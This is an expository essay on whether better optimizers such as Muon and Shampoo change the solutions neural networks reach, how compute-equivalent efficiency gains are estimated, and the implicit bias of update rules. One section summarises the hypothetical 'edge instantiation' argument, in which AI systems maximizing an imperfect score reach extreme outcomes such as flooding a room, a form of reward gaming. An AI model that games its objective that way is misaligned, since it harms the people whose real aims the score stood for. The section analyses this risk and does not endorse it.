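# Whether better optimizers and algorithmic efficiency change which solutions training finds

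## The question, three answers to it, and the optimizers it concerns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the function do well on a set of examples, and a number called the loss measures how badly it does. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the word that came next. Training starts from random weights, computes the gradient (the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest), moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, and repeats these two steps many thousands of times. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a change to the weights.

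Better optimizers may simply give the developer the same network for less money. Training might instead find a different network, with an equally low loss but different behavior on new inputs. Or it might push the training score so far that the network does well on the score and badly at whatever the score was meant to measure.

Whether a better optimizer changes the solution depends largely on the shape of the loss. Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its loss is $L = \tfrac12(100a^2 + b^2)$. This loss has one lowest point, at $a = b = 0$, and is steep in one direction and shallow in the other. If training starts at $a = b = 1$, gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 brings $a$ to zero in one step, but $b$ shrinks by only one per cent per step and takes about 460 steps to reach 0.01. A much larger step size doesn't help, because above 0.02 $a$ overshoots zero by more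 each time. Newton's method, which divides the slope in each direction by the curvature there, reaches the lowest point in a single step. Both methods lead to the same weights, so with a loss like this the optimizer can change only the speed of training.

Suppose a model predicts $a x_1 + b x_2$, and its only training example has the input (1, 1) and the correct answer 2. The loss $(a+b-2)^2$ is zero everywhere on the line $a+b=2$, including at $a=2, b=0$, at $a=b=1$, and at $a=0, b=2$. On the new input (1, 0), these three solutions predict 2, 1 and 0. The training data don't determine which prediction is right, so the solution that training finds depends on the starting weights and the path the optimizer takes from them.

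Neural networks resemble the second model. Their loss has many low points, some joined in flat-bottomed valleys and some far apart. Some of these points represent the same function with different weights, as when two neurons in a layer are swapped along with their connections. The low points that matter are those where networks behave differently, so it makes sense to judge a solution by what the network does on all inputs and not only by its loss.

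### The update rules

All the rules below start from the same gradient but differ in how they change it before updating the weights. Most of them in effect multiply it by a matrix, called the preconditioner, which rescales or rotates it.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) leaves the gradient alone:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $\eta$ for the step size, or learning rate, and $g_t$ for the gradient on a small random batch of examples. People usually add momentum, which replaces $g_t$ with a running total of recent gradients.

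Adam gives each weight its own step size:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Here $m_t$ is a running average of the gradient, $v_t$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The formula omits a small correction for the first steps. A weight whose gradient stays at 100 ends up moving at the same rate as one whose gradient stays at 1. AdamW, the version most commonly used to train language models, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

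Second-order optimizers use the curvature of the loss. The model for them all is Newton's method,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - H^{-1} g_t$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. It has one row and one column for every weight, so a network with a billion weights would need a matrix with $10^{18}$ entries, and nobody can store or invert that. K-FAC makes do with two small matrices per layer. If $G$ is the gradient of one layer, laid out in the shape of its weight matrix $W$, the update is $W \leftarrow W - \eta\, B^{-1} G A^{-1}$, where $A$ summarises the layer's inputs and $B$ the gradients at its outputs. Shampoo has a similar form but builds its two matrices from past gradients alone:

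$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, L_t^{-1/4}\, G_t\, R_t^{-1/4}, \qquad L_t = \sum_{s \le t} G_s G_s^\top, \quad R_t = \sum_{s \le t} G_s^\top G_s$$

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) treats Shampoo as a computationally practical non-diagonal counterpart of Adam. Adam's preconditioner is diagonal, so it scales the update to each weight separately. The off-diagonal entries of a non-diagonal preconditioner capture how changing one weight alters the gradient of another.

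Muon works on whole weight matrices too. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition $G = U S V^\top$, which splits it into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon takes the gradient matrix with momentum and throws the strengths away:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, U_t V_t^\top$$

If the gradient has singular values of 100 and 1, SGD moves a hundred times further along the first direction than along the second, while Muon moves equally far along both. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes Muon's aim as setting every non-zero singular value of the update to 1. Muon is closely related to Shampoo, although their formulas look different. If Shampoo's matrices are built from only the current gradient $G = U S V^\top$, so that $L = GG^\top$ and $R = G^\top G$, its update becomes $U S^{-1/2}\, S\, S^{-1/2} V^\top = U V^\top$,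 which is Muon's update without momentum.

Computing a singular value decomposition at every step would take too much computation, so Muon approximates one with repeated matrix multiplications called Newton–Schulz iterations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese family of large language models, describes a recipe that first scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1. Each iteration then turns every singular value $s$ into $as + bs^3 + cs^5$. For the first eight rounds the coefficients are 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315, which make small values grow quickly. For the last two they are 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which pull values near 1 onto 1. A singular value of 0.01 reaches about 0.40 after three rounds and 1.09 after four, then fluctuates between 0.7 and 1.12 until the last two rounds bring it to 1.006 and then 1.000.

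### Who trains with Muon

Muon matters for the wider question because developers have quickly adopted it for very large training runs. In *Kimi K2*, Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) describe a language model with one trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active at a time. They trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with a Muon variant called MuonClip, and they report no spikes in the loss. DeepSeek used Muon for most of DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. According to its report, DeepSeek chose Muon for faster convergence and more stable training. It kept AdamW for the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the layer that produces the final prediction, and some small components.

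Later models have also used Muon. *Motif 3* (August 2026) lists it as the main optimizer throughout training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) applies it separately to each attention head, one of the parallel units with which the network relates words to one another. According to that report, this works better than one update for all heads, and the GLM 5 and Kimi-K3 teams found the same. PyTorch, a standard software library for training networks, now includes Muon, with an option that rescales its steps so that learning rates tuned for AdamW can be reused.

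These teams cite speed, stability and performance as their reasons. Under Muon, the raw scores that attention heads compute can grow until training becomes unstable, and the Kimi and Motif teams both added a clipping rule to stop this growth. As Kimi describes it, the rule finds the largest score after each step and, if it exceeds a set threshold, shrinks the weights that produce the scores until the score is within the threshold. DeepSeek-V4 needed no clipping because its architecture already normalises the quantities involved. The growth hints that Muon does more than reach AdamW's weights sooner, but this is weak evidence, since models can differ in the size of some internal scores and still behave the same way.

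### Speed only

Researchers have tended to assume, rather than argue, that optimizers change only the speed of training, and critics of this view, Pascanu and colleagues, have spelled it out. By their account, sceptics from Minsky and Papert onwards doubted that a purely local rule such as gradient descent could find good weights in a landscape full of bad low points. Large networks proved them wrong. Studies then suggested that at scale the landscape is almost convex (shaped like a single bowl) and that local low points perform about as well as the global one. Researchers therefore adopted the tools of convex optimization and judged optimizers by how fast they converge, measured in steps, arithmetic operations or hours. On this view, the optimizer's job is to reach the bottom of the nearest basin as fast as possible.

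This view has a fair amount of support. Pascanu and colleagues themselves cite work in which separate low points are linked, so that weights partway between two of them also have a low loss. Other work they cite divides learning into a short early stage, in which the weights jump from basin to basin, and a much longer stage inside one locally bowl-shaped region. A better optimizer that acted only in the long stage would save time and change little else. But in the early stage, different optimizers take different paths and can end up in different basins. Also, "performs about as well" usually refers to accuracy on test examples drawn from the same source as the training data. Two networks can agree on those examples and still disagree on others, as the three models did with inputs (1, 0).

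### The kind of solution

Pascanu and colleagues argue that the optimizer is a source of inductive bias. It favours some kinds of solution over others, which can affect how sparse a network is, how it organises its internal representations, and how easily it forgets old tasks when it learns new ones. They also argue that the optimizer affects what a network can learn at all. An architecture fixes the set of functions that some choice of weights could produce, but training reaches only part of that set, and which part depends on the optimizer. For example, a recurrent neural network can in principle carry out any computation, but to learn some computations, training would have to cross regions where the gradient is almost zero, so gradient descent may never reach them.

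Pascanu and colleagues also give an example of an optimizer that does worse on the usual measure, convergence, but produces a sparse network. It multiplies each entry of the gradient by $|w|^\beta$, the size of the corresponding weight raised to a positive power. With $\beta = 1$, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundred times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights get stuck near zero and the network relies on the larger ones, so the small ones can be deleted after training with little harm. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution, and the accompanying experiments use small networks on handwritten digits.

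They raise two objections to their own position. The first is that whatever an optimizer can do, a rewriting of the model can do as well, so why not leave the optimizer alone? The sparse example bears this out. An earlier method, Power-propagation, gets its sparsity by replacing each weight $w$ with $\phi^\alpha$ and training $\phi$ instead. Leave signs aside and take a small gradient step on $\phi$, and $w$ changes by

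$$\Delta w \approx -\eta\,\alpha^2\, w^{\,2-2/\alpha}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

With $\alpha = 2$ this is the preconditioner above with $\beta = 1$, up to a constant. Pascanu and colleagues accept the equivalence but reply that some biases are easier to build into the update rule, and that someone who fine-tunes a large pretrained model cannot redesign its architecture but can still change how it learns. The second objection is that engineers should let data decide instead of building in preferences by hand. They answer that every optimizer already has biases, known or not, so it is better to understand and use them.

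Both objections concern whether people should use optimizers to shape solutions, and neither denies that optimizers have this effect. A defender of the speed-only view would have to argue that the effect is small compared with that of the data or the random starting weights, or that it fades as models and datasets grow. That is an empirical question, and experiments with two-layer networks trained on digits cannot settle it.

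### More extreme optima

The third answer comes from writing about hypothetical, very capable AI systems. Arbital's wiki entry *Edge instantiation*, last edited in 2016, describes someone who writes a scoring function that seems to give a high score to the outcome they want. It argues that the function's maximum will often lie at an edge of what is possible, at a point that a person would consider a bizarre instance of the outcome or not an instance at all.

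The entry's first example is Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the likely result was a universe tiled with microscopic smiley faces. A fixed stock of matter $M$ makes $M/m$ faces of mass $m$, so if the score counts faces and ignores their size, the best $m$ is the smallest that still qualifies as a face. The entry credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that when an objective covers only some of the variables, maximizing it tends to push the others, such as the size of the faces, to extreme values, even if the instruction is unambiguous.

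A toy case shows why the *amount* of optimization matters. Someone has ten hours to divide between work that a score measures, $x$, and work it doesn't, $y$, and wants to maximize $\sqrt{xy}$. This true value is 4 at $x=2$, peaks at 5 when $x=5$, and falls to 3 at $x=9$ and 0 at $x=10$, where the score is highest. Raising the score therefore increases the true value up to $x=5$ and reduces it after that.

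Milder instructions do not obviously fix this. Arbital describes an agent told to fill a cauldron, which scores 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. The agent can still raise its probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by building helpers that keep pouring and cause a flood. An agent that accepts any plan above 99.9 per cent would accept the flood as readily as four buckets, and a single maximizing step anywhere in its search could make it choose the flood. The entry also warns that a system with few options may behave normally but turn to extreme plans once it can search more widely.

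Its claims are hypotheses about agents that maximize a utility function, and it does not discuss gradient training. The argument carries over to gradient training only if the training score misses something people care about, the network is capable of the extreme behaviour, and training finds that behaviour. A better optimizer helps only with the last of these. The third answer is therefore compatible with the view that better optimizers only speed up training. An optimizer that follows the same path faster gets further along it on a fixed budget, and with an imperfect score that extra progress could be harmful.

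### What to hold equal

Two people can run the same pair of optimizers and reach opposite conclusions, because they stop training at different points.

The simplest comparison gives both optimizers the same number of steps. This favours the optimizer that does more computation per step, such as Shampoo over SGD, so it is fairer to give both the same amount of computation. *Muon* (2025) compared Muon with AdamW on language models and found that Muon reached a 2–4% lower final loss at equal compute. The two models then differ both in the loss they reached and in the path training took, so if one behaves worse on some test, the comparison can't show which difference is responsible.

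Stopping both at the same loss removes the first difference. In the same experiments, Muon reached any given loss with 48–52% of the computation AdamW used. People usually mean this figure when they call an optimizer twice as good, and it feeds into estimates of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. It doesn't measure whether the two models are alike at that loss. On the speed-only view they should be, while on Pascanu and colleagues' thesis they may differ, so a matched-loss comparison is the cleanest test between the two. It is a poor test of the edge argument, because it holds fixed the progress on the score that is supposed to do the damage.

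The remaining option is to train until nothing improves. Dragutinović and colleagues did this on a small task in which a network with several input and output channels learns to map four numbers to four vectors, but trains on only some pairings of channels. SGD and a simplified Muon both fitted the training pairs perfectly, but only the SGD network gave the right answers for the pairings it had never seen. More training could not have closed the gap, and the choice of optimizer determined which solution the network reached. This is a toy task, however, and developers of large language models generally stop earlier, when the budget or the data runs out. When the reward is imperfect, the edge argument predicts the worst results from training until the score stops rising.

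## How efficiency gains are counted, and what the count leaves out

Forecasters and developers usually describe a better training method as extra computing power. They measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and multiply a run's FLOP by a factor for better methods to get its effective compute. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, the research group Epoch AI treats effective compute as the key input to AI development, so spending on either chips or better algorithms increases the same input.

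Researchers call the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach a given score the compute-equivalent gain. A method that needs half the compute has a gain of 2. Most published estimates give one number, but the gain can depend on the size of the run, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function $f$. If an old method reaches some score with compute $C$, the new method reaches the same score with compute $C/f(C)$.

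### From two loss curves to one multiplier

To estimate a gain, researchers train models of several sizes with the old method and the new one, and fit a curve of loss against compute for each. They then choose a target loss, read off how much compute each method needs to reach it, and divide the old method's figure by the new one's.

Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, did this for AdamW and Muon. They trained language models with 399 million to 1.5 billion weights on 8.9 to 38.9 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token, these runs took between about $2\times10^{19}$ and $3.5\times10^{20}$ FLOP. They searched for the best settings for AdamW and reused them for Muon, so the comparison does not favour Muon through extra tuning. The fitted curves were

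$$L_{\text{AdamW}} = 2.608\, C^{-0.054}, \qquad L_{\text{Muon}} = 2.506\, C^{-0.052}$$

where $C$ is compute in a fixed unit. Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's FLOP to match its loss, a gain of $1/0.52 \approx 1.9$. A Muon run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would therefore count as about $1.9\times10^{25}$ FLOP of effective compute.

But that run is almost 30,000 times larger than the largest one in the experiment, and the two exponents are not quite the same. Setting the two losses equal shows how the ratio moves with scale:

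$$\frac{C_{\text{Muon}}}{C_{\text{AdamW}}} \propto C_{\text{AdamW}}^{\,0.054/0.052\,-\,1} \approx C_{\text{AdamW}}^{\,0.038}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the share of AdamW's compute that Muon needs by about 1.09. If the share is 52% at $10^{20}$ FLOP, it is about 81% at $10^{25}$, and a Muon run of that size counts as only $1.2\times10^{25}$ FLOP of AdamW training. The exponents have only three decimal places, and rounding alone could put the share at $10^{25}$ FLOP anywhere from about 65% to just over 100%. The difference between the exponents may be noise, so 81% isn't a forecast, but the curves don't justify assuming the share stays at 52% up to $10^{25}$ FLOP. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) has the largest direct comparison among these studies. Muon matched or beat AdamW on benchmarks there, in models that took about $5\times10^{22}$ FLOP, which is 200 times less than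 $10^{25}$.

Other teams' measurements of the same two optimizers vary. The experiments in *Muon* agree with Liu and colleagues, but in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), on models with up to about 4 billion weights, Muon needed only 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss, a 1.1- to 1.2-fold gain. Part of the disagreement may come from batch size, the number of tokens processed before each optimizer step. In both of those papers, Muon's advantage held or grew as batches got larger.

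The gain also depends on the rest of the training setup. Liu and colleagues found that the original Muon lost much of its advantage in larger models. It initially trained a model of 800 million weights faster than AdamW did, but some weights then grew too large. Adding weight decay, which AdamW already uses, fixed the problem.

### Equal scores count as equal

The count treats networks with equal scores as equal, so a gain of 1.9 leaves open whether Muon and AdamW find the same network.

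The choice of score also matters. Liu and colleagues trained two copies of a model, one with AdamW and one with Muon, on 1.2 trillion tokens each. The model has 15 billion weights, of which 2.2 billion are active at a time.

| Test | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 45.3 | 43.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.1 | 19.8 |
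| HumanEval (writing code) | 29.3 | 37.2 |

Muon's gain is about 1 when the target is MMLU, below 1 when it is BBH, and well above 1 when it is HumanEval. Liu and colleagues noticed that Muon did especially well on mathematics and code and asked others to investigate why. The evidence is thin. They tested both models partway through a longer training schedule, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the eight-point gap amounts to about 13 problems. They also matched the models on compute rather than loss, so Muon's lower loss may explain part of the pattern.

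Estimates that compare finished models from different companies leave out even more. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) define the gain as $C_b/C_e$, the compute of a baseline model divided by the compute of an equally good but more efficient one. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million, and the two scored about the same, so they calculate a gain of about 11. The calculation requires only similar scores, although the models differ in architecture, training data and hardware. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge such confounding factors.

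### The same loss for less, or a lower loss for the same

A developer can use an efficiency gain to save compute or to reach a lower loss. A team that planned to use $10^{25}$ FLOP with AdamW could switch to Muon, stop at the same loss and, if the 52% figure holds at that scale, save nearly half the compute. Or it could use all $10^{25}$ FLOP and reach the loss that AdamW would have reached with $1.9\times10^{25}$. On the AdamW curve above, multiplying compute by 1.92 multiplies the loss by $1.92^{-0.054} \approx 0.965$, a drop of 3.5%. This is consistent with the 2–4% lower final loss at equal compute in *Muon*.

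The second choice means more optimization even if Muon changes only speed, because the run ends with the network that AdamW would have produced with almost twice the budget. Developers seem to have mostly made this choice. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, so developers have used better methods along with bigger budgets, not in place of them.

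### Which gains can change the network

Effective compute adds together improvements that act on training in very different ways.

Some efficiency gains only make the arithmetic faster. FlashAttention, for example, computes the same result as older attention code but moves less data in and out of memory. Apart from rounding, the same number of training steps produces the same network. A developer gets a different network only by using the saved time for more training. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, improvements like this cut time and energy without changing the number of FLOP, so a count in FLOP leaves them out.

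Rebalancing splits a fixed budget differently between the size of the model and the amount of text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally, and researchers call their recipe Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues take as the truth Hoffmann's formula for the loss of a model with $N$ weights and $D$ tokens,

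$$L = \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}} + 1.69$$

and work out how much the older recipe wastes. With $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, the Kaplan recipe gives a model with 50 billion weights and 43 billion tokens of text, and a loss of about 2.22. The Chinchilla recipe reaches that loss with $3.5\times10^{21}$ FLOP, by training 3.2 billion weights on 182 billion tokens. The gain is 3.7. These two networks count as equals, but one is 16 times larger and the other has seen four times as much text, and it would be surprising if they behaved alike on every input.

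A new architecture changes the set of functions that a network can represent. The largest such change in language modelling was the move from the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, to the Transformer, which relates all the tokens to one another directly. When Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of both, the part of the loss that training can remove fell with compute $C$ as $C^{-0.067}$ for the LSTM and $C^{-0.093}$ for the Transformer. Because the exponents differ, the Transformer's efficiency gain depends on the loss at which it is measured. The gain was 7.9-fold at one loss and 29-fold at a lower one, and by the fitted curves it grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

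Better data can change the solution most directly, because it changes which networks have a low loss. In the earlier model that predicts $a x_1 + b x_2$, every pair of weights with $a+b=2$ fit the one training example. Adding a second example, (1, 0) with answer 2, leaves only $a=2, b=0$.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effect of data from everything else. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them, with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. Losses on different collections aren't comparable, so their target was the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the 2025 data gave a 12.0-fold gain over the 2019 data, while the 2025 recipe, including its optimizer, gave a 3.7-fold gain over its predecessor. They describe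 the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, since adding a data effect to a recipe effect predicts most of the variation in the scores. But the combined gain was about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give. They also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from worse text.

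A new optimizer leaves the data, the architecture and the loss function unchanged, so the loss has the same low points and only the path to them changes. A new architecture or dataset, by contrast, almost certainly gives a different network.

Optimizers also account for a small share of the measured gains. Gundlach and colleagues found that AdamW was 1.67 times as efficient as SGD on a small Transformer, and that the gap hardly changed with scale. Even that figure depends on tuning. They trained SGD with a small batch size and strong momentum, following a study that had nearly closed the gap between the two optimizers, and found it nearly impossible to scale up SGD with batches larger than 128.

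The same optimizer can help one network more than another. Adam helps Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers. When Gundlach and colleagues measured improvements one at a time and multiplied the results, they predicted that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Removing one part from a system built around it exaggerates what that part contributed. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might do far worse than it did in a Model T.

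### Yearly rates

A widely cited 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of nearly threefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of that gain. Their small-scale experiments accounted for less than a factor of 10. They then extended their fitted curves to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, a typical training budget for 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Moving from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling 3.7, and everything else 2.6.

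The first two factors make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the factors multiply. On this account, most of what people call algorithmic progress came from two ideas whose benefits grew with compute, and a developer with a small compute budget gained far less. But the total is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million weights. Changing the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, with the curves held fixed at the scale of the experiments. The two factors still account for most of the gain across that range.

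Sanderson and colleagues found a similar division in experiments with a small language model at two sizes. The improvements they classed as independent of compute gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. The improvements they expected to help mainly at scale made the smaller model worse and only matched the baseline in the larger one. Estimates for a single improvement can differ widely between studies. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token, at about 7, while Gundlach and colleagues put it at 2 or less.

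The measured rate of efficiency improvement also depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without changing anything else. The developer's algorithms improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over them grows with compute, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers.

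Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a single capability number for each model. They fitted it to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with the formula

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They assumed that $C_m = k \ln F + B$, where $F$ is training compute in FLOP, $k$ is how much capability rises with $\ln F$, and $B$ rises as methods improve. They estimated $k = 0.168$ from three generations of Meta's Llama models, and found that $B$ rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability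 fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$ a year. Equivalently, capability at fixed compute rose by about 0.3 a year, a little over a quarter of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their scale.

A second definition of progress follows the models with the highest $B$ for their date instead of the most capable ones. It includes a small model that does well for its compute, even if larger models beat it. This definition gives a rate of about 9-fold a year. Both rates are very uncertain, with ranges of 1 to 50 for the first definition and 3 to 40 for the second, mainly because $k$ is hard to pin down. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the improvement. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives 4-fold a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold.

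These rates differ partly because they measure different things. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* gives 1.57-fold a year for small models on easy tests, while Ho and colleagues' 6-fold is for the best models on many benchmarks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out the same problem in three estimates of about 3-fold to 4-fold a year. Two are for the cost of training, and the third is for the cost of running a finished model, which has fallen mostly because developers train small models to imitate large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

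A single capability score also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues give OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 the same score, 2.51, and their formula predicts scores for some of Anthropic's Claude models that are too low on a coding benchmark and too high on one that uses images. Epoch AI lists similar limits for *GATE*, which reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension, does not capture how gains vary with scale, and leaves out the availability and quality of data.

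The count also mixes different training objectives. Since late 2024, every model that advanced the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data has been a reasoning model, which developers train further with rewards to work through problems at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Effective compute therefore counts better text prediction and higher reward as the same kind of improvement, although rewards can be flawed in ways that text prediction is not.

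## Which of many equally good solutions each update rule selects

In a simple model, we can work out exactly which zero-loss solution each update rule reaches. This shows the rule's implicit bias, which is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

### One training example, three solutions

Suppose a linear model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, starts with both weights at zero, and is trained on a single example with input $x = (2, 1)$ and correct answer $y = 5$. With a squared-error loss, the gradient is the prediction error times the input, so its first entry is always twice its second.

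Small gradient steps therefore raise $w_1$ twice as fast as $w_2$ and stop at (2, 1), where the prediction is 4 + 1 = 5. A rule that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry raises both weights equally and stops at (5/3, 5/3). Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry, raises only $w_1$ and stops at (2.5, 0).

| Rule | Final weights | Prediction on (0, 1) | Root of summed squares | Largest weight | Sum of weights |
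|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | (2, 1) | 1 | **2.24** | 2 | 3 |
| Sign steps | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 | 2.36 | **1.67** | 3.33 |
| Largest entry only | (2.5, 0) | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |

All three solutions have zero loss, but they disagree about the input (0, 1).

Adam ends at the sign solution here, if we ignore its small constant $\epsilon$. Its running average of the gradient is twice as large for $w_1$ as for $w_2$, and so is the square root of its running average of squared gradients. Dividing the first by the second cancels the factor of two. Muon ends at (2, 1), as gradient descent does. A single row of weights has only one singular value, so making all the singular values equal changes the step's length but not its direction. Muon's bias appears only in matrices with at least two rows and two columns.

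A fixed preconditioner $P$ can be handled in the same way. Every step is a multiple of $Px$, so the final weights must be a multiple of $Px$ too, and the multiple has to make the prediction equal $y$:

$$w = \frac{P x\, y}{x^\top P x}$$

Without preconditioning, this gives (2, 1). Halving the step for $w_1$, so that $P = \text{diag}(\tfrac12, 1)$, gives (5/3, 5/3). For every pair of weights that fits this example, some positive definite $P$ leads to that pair.

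### Each rule measures a step differently

The last three columns of the table measure the size of the weights using three different norms, and each update rule's solution is the smallest on one of them. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values.

Steepest descent under a norm takes the step that lowers the loss most among all steps of a given size in that norm. Suppose the gradient is (2, 1) and the step has size 1. Under the L∞ norm, each weight can move by 1. To first order, moving both lowers the loss by 2 + 1 = 3, while moving only the first lowers it by 2, so the best step is the sign step. Under the L1 norm, the sizes of the two moves must add up to 1. Moving only the first weight lowers the loss by 2 and an even split lowers it by 1.5, so the best step is coordinate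 descent. Under the L2 norm, the best step follows the negative gradient.

In 2024 Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse interpreted several modern optimizers in this way, and Pascanu and colleagues infer from their work that each optimizer regularizes the network under its own norm. For Muon that norm is the spectral norm, a matrix's largest singular value. If no singular value of the update may exceed 1, the loss falls fastest when they all equal 1, which gives the update $UV^\top$.

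*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that, for linear models with a squared-error loss, some update rules but not all end at the zero-loss solution that is smallest in their own norm. Gradient descent ends at the zero-loss solution nearest to the starting weights in L2 distance, because the gradient is always a weighted sum of the training inputs and the weights cannot move in any direction perpendicular to all of them. Neither the step size nor the choice of batches changes this, and neither does momentum if the weights start at zero. A fixed preconditioner $P$ gives a similar result, with a norm that depends on $P$.

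The conclusion can fail for other norms. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example with three weights that start at zero, trained by steepest descent under the L4/3 norm, which lies between L1 and L2. The final solution depends on the step size, and even with infinitely small steps it isn't the smallest solution in that norm. The example with a single input doesn't show this problem because its gradient always points in the same direction. With several inputs, the model fits some sooner than others, so the gradient changes direction during training.

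Step size can matter in another way when the preconditioner depends on the current weights. In a second example, Gunasekar and colleagues take one finite step followed by infinitely small ones, and show that almost any size of first step leads to a different solution from the one that infinitely small steps alone would reach. So for some rules, a change that seems only to speed up training, such as a larger learning rate, also changes the solution.

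### Margins

The results are clearer for classification. Suppose each example has a label of +1 or −1, and the model assigns the class by the sign of its score $w \cdot x$. Let $z$ be the label times the score, so $z$ is positive when the model is right. The usual loss for one example is $\log(1 + e^{-z})$.

This loss never reaches zero. Once the model classifies every training example correctly, doubling all the weights doubles every $z$ and lowers the loss further, from 0.049 at $z = 3$ to 0.0025 at $z = 6$. The weights therefore keep growing as long as training continues. Under gradient descent they grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so they grow about as much between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000 as in the first 1,000 steps. Growth alone doesn't change any classification, because the class depends only on the direction of $w$. The direction the weights settle into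 therefore determines the final classifier.

The answer involves the margin, which is the score of the least certain training example divided by the size of the weights:

$$\gamma(w) = \min_i \frac{y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The direction with the largest margin depends on the norm used to measure the margin. For the single training input (2, 1) with label +1, the direction (2, 1) has the largest L2 margin, (1, 1) the largest L∞ margin and (1, 0) the largest L1 margin. On a new input (1, −1.5), these directions give scores of 0.5, −0.5 and 1, so (1, 1) puts it in the opposite class from the other two.

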